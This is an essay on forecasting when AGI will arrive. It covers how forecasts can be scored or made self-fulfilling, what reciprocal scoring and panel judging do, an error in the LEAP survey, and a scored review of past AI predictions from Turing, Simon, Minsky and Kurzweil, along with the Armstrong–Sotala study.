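Coherence also limits how much a forecast should move in total. The squares of the revisions, added up until the question closes, have an expected total of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first probability. (A coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, so the expected square of the final probability is *p*² plus this total. The final probability is either 0 or 1, so its expected square is *p*.) For a forecaster who starts at 40%, the expected total is 0.24. Each ten-point revision adds 0.01, so someone who revises by ten points every month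 for five years reaches 0.60. That is two and a half times the expected total, which suggests that much of the movement was a response to noise.

Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. A stubborn person who says 40% every month will pass for years. The tests are also harder to apply to a crowd, whose members come and go. In the discussion *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, one commenter explains that group medians can fail to add up even when every member is consistent. The same thing can happen inside one person's forecast. Imagine three equally likely futures:

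| Future | First AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 2 | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2035 and 2040, five years apart, while the median gap is two years. Nobody has made an error.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts of AGI, unlike forecasts of an eclipse, may affect when the event happens, because investors, researchers and governments act on them. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up the work, and pessimistic ones may do the opposite. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation that the number of components on a chip was growing steadily. The American semiconductor industry then built its planning around it, and companies feared falling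 behind if they didn't keep pace.

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose A's 50% forecast for 2030 frightens governments into halting the largest AI projects, and AGI doesn't arrive. B then gets the better score, although A may have been right about what would have happened without the warning.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast by choosing a number that will be correct after they react. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% if nobody expects it, and that warnings reduce it, so that publishing a probability *f* makes the true chance 0.6 − 0.4*f*. Publishing 60% would make the true chance 36%. The only forecast that would stay correct is about 43%, the solution of *f* = 0.6 − 0.4*f*. In practice, nobody knows the size of the reaction, and one person's forecast rarely has much effect. The problem is more serious when a whole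 industry shares a view. If companies invest because they all expect AGI by a certain year, its arrival on time doesn't show that the original evidence was good.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasters deal with political reactions by excluding them. Lifland and his co-authors, for instance, assumed no deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027. This is a reasonable way to separate a technical question from a political one, but if a slowdown happens, the forecast can't be scored. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional statements as genuine predictions, though narrower ones, because they limit what we should expect only when the condition holds.

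A forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be scored if one happens, so forecasters can keep themselves accountable by also giving the chance of a slowdown and the chance of AGI if there is one. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of no slowdown before 2035, a 50% chance of AGI by then if there is none, and a 10% chance if there is one. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. An observer can score both the 38% and the 70% whether or not there is a slowdown.

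Slowdowns also probably don't happen at random. Governments are most likely to impose a pause when AGI looks close. The forecasts that can still be scored would then come disproportionately from histories in which AI looked less threatening, and people who expected AGI early would look like worse forecasters than they are.

The same connection makes it risky to infer the effect of a pause from a pair of conditional forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* with mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, while believing that mandates save lives, because governments impose them when deaths are high. Likewise, a forecaster could think AGI by 2035 more likely given a pause in 2030, since a pause would be a sign that AGI was near. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what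 would happen if a policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. That is the question policymakers care about, but usually nobody can observe the answer, because a policy is either adopted or not, and only one of the two outcomes can be seen.

Forecasters also have to say in advance how large a delay counts as a slowdown. Export controls, a court order against one company or a two-month safety review could each delay AI a little, so without a threshold, someone whose date has passed can nearly always find a delay to blame.

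### Long-range forecasts in other fields

If people could forecast comparable things decades ahead, that would be some reason to take AGI dates seriously, but there is very little evidence on whether they can. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one, but found it hard to learn much from any of them. The old forecasts were often vaguely worded, and most forecasters gave no probabilities, so their calibration couldn't be measured. Few studies included a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with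 the most prominent forecasting exercises ever went back to check the results, which probably did little to motivate the forecasters.

Research on forecasting tournaments mostly concerns periods much shorter than twenty-five years. Typical questions in the Good Judgment Project closed within six months. On longer questions, about 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at leaning toward the right answer. Superforecasters did clearly better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the evidence covers only about a year.

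*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence. In 1988, Philip Tetlock asked 13 people for the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people a similar set of questions and added 40 questions about whether national borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The base-rate forecast gives every case the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

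| Topic | Years ahead | How often change happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

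The nuclear specialists did impressively well. They gave an average chance of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to countries that didn't, while working through about one country a minute. The border specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors on that topic grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but doesn't establish much more. All the successes on nuclear weapons depend on three events, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and say that the results came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A related article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, looks at how well the forecasters ranked cases that happened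 above cases that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The most likely explanation, according to the article, is that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters were also unusually good.

Forecasters have no past AGIs to learn from, and AI is moving quickly. The nuclear specialists, by contrast, knew which countries had weapons programmes, and several countries had already built a bomb from well-understood physics.

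A smaller part of the study is more like forecasting AGI. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which hadn't happened since 1945. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years, and the other forecasters at 13%. No attack occurred, so the specialists got better scores. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had occurred by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists understood the risk or were lucky. If the true risk had been 5% *a year*, there would still have been a 28% chance of no attack in 25 years.

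The study also found that most people whose first estimate was 10% or higher gave estimates for later dates that were too low, assuming the yearly chance stays constant. On that assumption, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over twenty-five. Someone who thinks hard about the next five years of AI and then adds a bit for later decades could make the same mistake. The error would be larger if the yearly chance is rising.

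### Using nearer milestones

Instead of waiting for a long-range forecast to resolve, researchers can score forecasters on events that will happen sooner. This gives quick feedback, and there can be enough such events to measure calibration. Todd did something similar with recent AI forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

The weakness is the link between the milestone and AGI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". Two forecasters might both expect AI to win a certain programming contest next year but disagree completely about AGI, because one of them thinks contests have little to do with it. An AI win would then give no reason to trust one forecaster over the other on AGI. Someone can also predict test scores very well by following trends, without knowing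 what happens after machines get full marks.

Forecasters can state in advance how a near-term result would change their long-range forecasts. Suppose forecaster A gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if AI agents run a small company unaided by 2028, and 50% if they don't, while forecaster B gives 40% and 10%. The milestone matters far more to B's forecast, and once 2028 is over, everyone can see whether B changes it as promised. Tetlock and colleagues propose this sort of commitment for disputes between schools of thought. Each side states beforehand how likely it considers a result and how far the result would change its mind, and reviewers keep track of who makes excuses afterwards. This makes it harder to hold a view that no evidence could change, though it doesn't reveal when AGI will arrive.

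### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without using the outcome. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

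That reasoning depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do the research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or just say zero. Each of these outcomes is stable, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If at least one person always does the research and the others know it, 500 million becomes the only stable answer. Friends might also collude, and forecasters might ignore private information because the other group won't have it. Large groups reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

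Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The first could win prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both were better than the lottery group's. On a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on real outcomes.

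The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, and that their forecasts will be accurate when the panel they are predicting is accurate. The superforecasters were good at questions a few weeks ahead, but nobody knows whether any panel is good at dating AGI. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each person's information is centred on the true answer, so that errors cancel in a large group. If everyone shares a bias, perhaps from reading the same few trend charts, the method rewards forecasts that share it and penalises anyone who corrects for it.

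A market version has a similar difficulty. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may end at random after any forecast. It pays most participants by how close their forecasts are to that of the last forecaster, who has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know the most. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside it gives the price a value. The paper also discusses an earlier market on whether scientific results would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The organisers paid traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the market would have worked without that expectation.

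### Letting a panel decide

The remaining option is to name judges who will decide later whether the event happened. Muehlhauser thinks this can make almost any vague forecast precise, but the forecaster then has to predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen. He cites a Metaculus question on a disputed form of nuclear energy, for which three named physicists would settle any disagreement.

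LEAP's organisers ran into trouble with this in 2025. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The published report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that three different questions had become mixed up, and works through what one person should answer to each:

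| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress is rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

For the second answer, titotal supposes that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the total is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%. The third answer is an average, rather than a probability, and combines the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case, about 86% and 20%. That average is the best answer only if the organisers score by squared error. If they score by absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the share in the more likely case.

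The third question was the one used in the survey, but the second appeared in a footnote to the report and the first in the main text. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and many respondents probably mixed up the questions too. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to doing so. The organisers corrected the report's wording, but we still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind.

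The organisers had good reasons for involving the panel. They wanted a question they could score, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that if a stubborn panelist, Bob, will call progress rapid whatever happens, it's useful to have him predict what the others will say. titotal replies that nobody can separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel using a single number. Somebody who answers 50% might expect a well-informed panel and an even chance of rapid progress, or might think the panelists will choose at random. titotal would ask directly for the chance of rapid progress and add questions about the panel that the organisers can score. That seems right, and it would take respondents only a little longer. titotal also says that the problem affects one question out of 18, and the organisers maintain that it doesn't change their main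 findings.

Settling a forecast by vote works best when the answer is obvious, but that is also when a vote is least needed. LEAP's date for AGI depends on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, and the disputes of 2026 suggest that experts could disagree about the same system. The panelists would also be judging their own predictions, and someone who forecast rapid progress in 2025 has a reason to see it in 2030. Judges who had never made a forecast would give a more trustworthy verdict.

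## What past predictions of machine intelligence got right and wrong

Most of the famous predictions about AI that can be scored were right about the event but wrong about the year, often by decades. A few put the date too late. People mostly remember old AI predictions as failures, but getting the year wrong is a different mistake from predicting something that never happens.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
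|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators pick out the person no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Happened by 2025 | Right event, about 25 years too early |
| Turing, 1952: no machine stands a chance if interrogators can ask anything | Holds until at least 2052 | Arguably false by 2025 | Perhaps 27 years too late |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 | Right event, 30 years too early |
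| Simon, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Happened by 2026 at the latest | Right event, up to 59 years too early |
| Simon, 1957: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test | Too vague to score |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Hasn't happened | Wrong event so far |
| Gelernter, 1960: machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Happened by 2026 at the latest | Right event, up to 63 years too early |
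| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Still in dispute in 2026 | Decades too early |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the chess champion | Late 1990s | Happened in 1997 | Right |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | A five-minute version by 2025 | Right on that version |

### Turing's two dates

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game and predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

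No machine had met Turing's standard by 2000. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute tests in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a laconic 19-year-old who likes video games. Without that persona, they took it for the human 36% of the time, which still meets the standard.

Turing's bar was lower than the test's reputation suggests. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled 23% of interrogators in the same experiment, only seven points short of his 30% threshold. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Turing's hardware estimate was further off. He expected a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to be enough, but Llama 3.1, which also passed with the persona, has 405 billion parameters. Even at one binary digit per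 parameter, that is about 400 times his figure.

Turing also thought that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That was wrong in 2000, and the replies to the *Nature* comment of February 2026 suggest it's still wrong.

In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. He said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, so taken literally, his prediction was too pessimistic by at least 27 years. It may still hold if he meant long questioning by experts, which Jones and Bergen didn't try.

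### Simon, Gelernter and Minsky

Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a banquet talk to operations researchers in November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). None came true in time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that no program could yet play even amateur chess. The program Simon had built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

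Simon's theorem prediction was just as far off. One reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 counts as "important" on any reasonable reading. An earlier result might count on a more generous reading, which would make Simon's error smaller.

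Simon didn't specify which critics would have to agree for his music prediction to come true. His fourth prediction was about psychologists rather than machines, and it is the only one of the four whose predicted event seems not to have happened. But he allowed theories to take the form of "qualitative statements" about programs, and a determined defender could interpret that phrase very broadly.

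Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is usually dated to 1965, but it goes back to 1960. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts in their original context, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and jobs that depend on face-to-face contact. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so the context doesn't clearly weaken the claim. Either way, the prediction's deadline of 1980 was much too early.

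Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, made a bolder claim in 1960, saying that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called it the first prediction with a short enough deadline for events to have completely discredited it. Machines did eventually prove such theorems. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers.

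Marvin Minsky may not have made the prediction he is most often quoted for. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely move along a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of this is from 1981, so it doesn't establish what Minsky thought in 1970.

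Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. That deadline passed in the 1990s, when machines still couldn't hold a convincing conversation.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his predicted date had moved sixteen years later. A forecaster who started out knowing nothing about the yearly chance of such a machine arriving, and learned only that it hadn't arrived yet, would postpone the median date at the same rate.

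### Forecasts from computing power

Researchers doing a literature search for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, according to Muehlhauser, who came across several others missing from their collection. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of the three, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. All three projected the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Forecasts of this kind can be right about the hardware and wrong about AI, because a powerful enough computer still needs the right software. According to MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, the writer Vernor Vinge made a similar forecast in 1993 and acknowledged this problem in 2003.

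The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on trends, and did best when the trend measured what he was predicting. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and in 1990 he extended that progress to predict that a program would beat the human champion very close to 1997, the year it happened. Specialists did worse when David Levy asked 43 participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship the same question. MIRI reports that one named the right year, 13 guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one said never. Eleven of the late guesses were for 2010 or after.

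Kurzweil's broader record is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to judge the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a reason not to rely on his account of his successes. His forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 came true early if a five-minute test with an ordinary interrogator counts. It is still uncertain whether a computer will pass stricter versions by then.

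### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and thinks some, but not all, of the earliest researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. One reason was that many of them thought a program that played great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour.

Others objected at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman considered Simon's predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958). John Pierce of Bell Labs listened to McCarthy and Minsky make their case in 1961 and asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that year that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

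The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three-fifths chose periods that ended by 2022, so MIRI is too generous when it says these experts "did pretty well" on the grounds that the most common answer was more than 50 years. Still, the group was far more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

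Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He can't be sure, since he already knows what happened, but the arguments for caution were in print at the time.

### The Armstrong–Sotala study

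The best-known study of the whole record is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they named a year with a 50% chance, he used that. If they dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. These rules can mislead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later review by a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that "within about 100 years" would be dated fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", though people probably mean much the same by both.

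Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of 62 forecasts labelled expert (34%) and 13 of 33 labelled non-expert (39%). A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check during the forecaster's career. Experts and non-experts seemed to make the same predictions, and both resembled 15 old predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

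Researchers have also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds onto computers. Each predicted date fell around the colleague's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, stated the observation as a law in 2007.

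Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than the 17% or so expected if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years they expected to wait. If the Maes-Garreau law were true, older people should expect shorter waits. Some people may still assume that AI will come in their lifetime, but the pattern Maes noticed among a few colleagues doesn't hold in the larger collection.

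### The corrections

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Both researchers accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in his *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, credited the correction to their decision to share the data.

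Armstrong then grouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field. The table combines his results with the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
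| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, though the medians for futurists and others come from only six people each. Predictions cluster around twenty years most strongly among AGI researchers and futurists. Some of them presumably chose their field because they thought AGI was near, so we can't tell from their predictions whether studying AGI makes people better at predicting when it will arrive.

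The comparison with failed predictions was also flawed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that predictions of AI within a short time are overrepresented among those that have already failed. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year sets and one of the thirty-year sets have. Half of the failures are therefore ten-year predictions, although only a third of all predictions were. If failed predictions resemble the whole collection, newer predictions must differ from older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

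The predicted wait for machine intelligence looks about the same in predictions made before and after 2000. The exceptions are the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the founders of AI probably were unusually optimistic, at least in public.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. The median date under Armstrong's method stayed at 2030. That date is still in the future and only three years earlier than the Metaculus median as of February 2026, even though people cite the collection as evidence that AI predictions are poor.

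### Does past failure predict future failure?

People who distrust current timelines often argue from this record. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have repeatedly given dates for human-level AI.
2. All the dates that have come due passed without it.
3. The predictions we know about fairly represent the ones people made.
4. Today's forecasters use similar methods in a similar situation.
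5. So today's dates will probably pass without it too.

Every predicted date for AGI that has passed so far was wrong, at least on the stricter definitions of AGI, but these failures are less informative than they seem. Any date that passes before AGI arrives is a miss, however good the forecaster. Even if AGI arrives in 2027, every prediction that came due by the end of 2026 will have failed. The long wait is some evidence against people who expected AGI soon, but the 100% failure rate adds nothing to that evidence. Predictions about chess or theorems are more informative because those events have happened, so we can check whether a forecaster's date was too early or too late.

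The known predictions also aren't a fair sample. People with exciting views have more reason to publish them, and the public remembers the boldest predictions. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, and the rest gave similar dates. Muehlhauser notes that almost no early AI publications mention how fast the field would move. If the cautious researchers didn't publish their expectations, the surviving predictions make the field look more foolish than it was.

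The number of failed predictions also overstates how many independent failures there were. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions come from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one person, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other can make the same mistake. The AI boom of the 1980s adds few failures, because investors were mostly excited about "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks, and few people were predicting human-level AI. The field has had several waves of hype, but only the one that ended around 1973 produced many predicted dates for human-level AI that have since proved wrong.

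The premise that the forecasts used similar methods matters most. Simon and Minsky guessed from a few early successes, while Kurzweil's chess forecast extended two decades of measurements. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but the timing of new ideas is much harder to predict. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly expected everyone in his audience to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some to see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none to see a proof about a particular irrational number. The result about the number was proved in the 1930s and Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, while the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

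A forecaster with a measured trend is therefore in a better position than Simon was, but only if they are measuring the right thing. In 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Programs reached that strength, and general intelligence didn't follow. Someone could have predicted the chess date perfectly and still been wrong about AGI by decades. To dismiss the old failures, today's forecasters need both better data and a reason to think that what they measure leads to AGI.

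Optimists can also make the mistake of assuming that because the other side was wrong before, it will be wrong again. Gelernter defended his number theory prediction by recalling that, three years earlier, most people had thought his geometry machine wouldn't exist by 1960. The sceptics' error about that machine was weak evidence that they were wrong about number theory.

Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress often enough to matter. The chess specialists of 1989 did, and in 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate than several decades for how long it would take to get machines that could build ever smarter machines. Few people would defend that number in 2026, when AI is already speeding up its own development. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported that most experts were surprised by how fast language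 models improved in 2022 and 2023.

The record supports less confidence in any date that rests on judgement alone. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and predicting when AGI will arrive offers neither. They conclude that forecasters should be much less certain, not that they should all move their dates back. A forecaster who takes this advice should give more probability to both early and late years. Someone who is sure that AGI is a century away only because it feels hard is making the same kind of guess that Simon made in 1957.

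## Analogies of slow progress toward a distant goal

Many early predictions were based on the assumption that a program able to do a little of what people can do is partway to doing all of it. Critics have attacked that assumption since the 1960s, usually with analogies, and its defenders have answered with their own.

### A continuum and a tree

The computer scientist Paul Armer suggested placing machines and people on a single continuum of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 anthology of AI papers, *Computers and Thought*, with this idea. They put existing programs at the low end, but said nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum" and saw no reason why researchers shouldn't reach the human level. Armer more cautiously allowed that machines might have an upper limit, but saw no evidence that the machines of the day were close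 to it.

Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, by that definition, anyone who climbs a tree has made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". One claim he had in mind came from their anthology, which described a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary as an important initial step toward discovering how people understand things.

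Dreyfus also compared AI to alchemy. Alchemists distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold they still wouldn't accept that their methods couldn't do it. In a footnote, he rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who points out that nobody has proved the philosopher's stone can't be found. This is a good answer to the argument that nobody has found a hurdle, because people may lack a proof that something is impossible only because they don't understand it well enough. But the alchemists' goal was possible, since, as Dreyfus says, people eventually got gold from lead by working on the atomic nucleus.

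The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had seen the same mistake in machine translation. He called it the first-step fallacy, which means treating early success as proof that more of the same will reach the goal. In the first year of research, people quickly solved many problems and felt that a working system was close, but those problems turned out to be the easy ones. Dreyfus reports that five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, and mainly learned how complicated language is. When he restated the argument in 2012, he used the analogy of a person climbing a hill to reach the sky. He also concluded, more strongly, that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible.

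### What the argument assumes

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress on some measure is real.
2. The method producing that progress has a ceiling.
3. The ceiling is below the goal.
4. So the progress is no evidence that the method will reach the goal.

Both sides accept the first premise. The second is nearly trivial, since every method has some limit. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, and the tree analogy gives no reason to believe it. We accept it for the tree because we already know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is. Nobody in 1965 knew the equivalent facts about AI. Most of the programs Dreyfus criticised used rules of thumb to search through possibilities, and nobody knew how far that method would go or how far it needed to go.

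A weaker version of the argument is that the ceiling might be low, so early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. This is correct, and it is enough to refute anyone who treats a first step as proof. The much stronger conclusion that progress is *no evidence* follows only if we already know roughly where the ceiling is.

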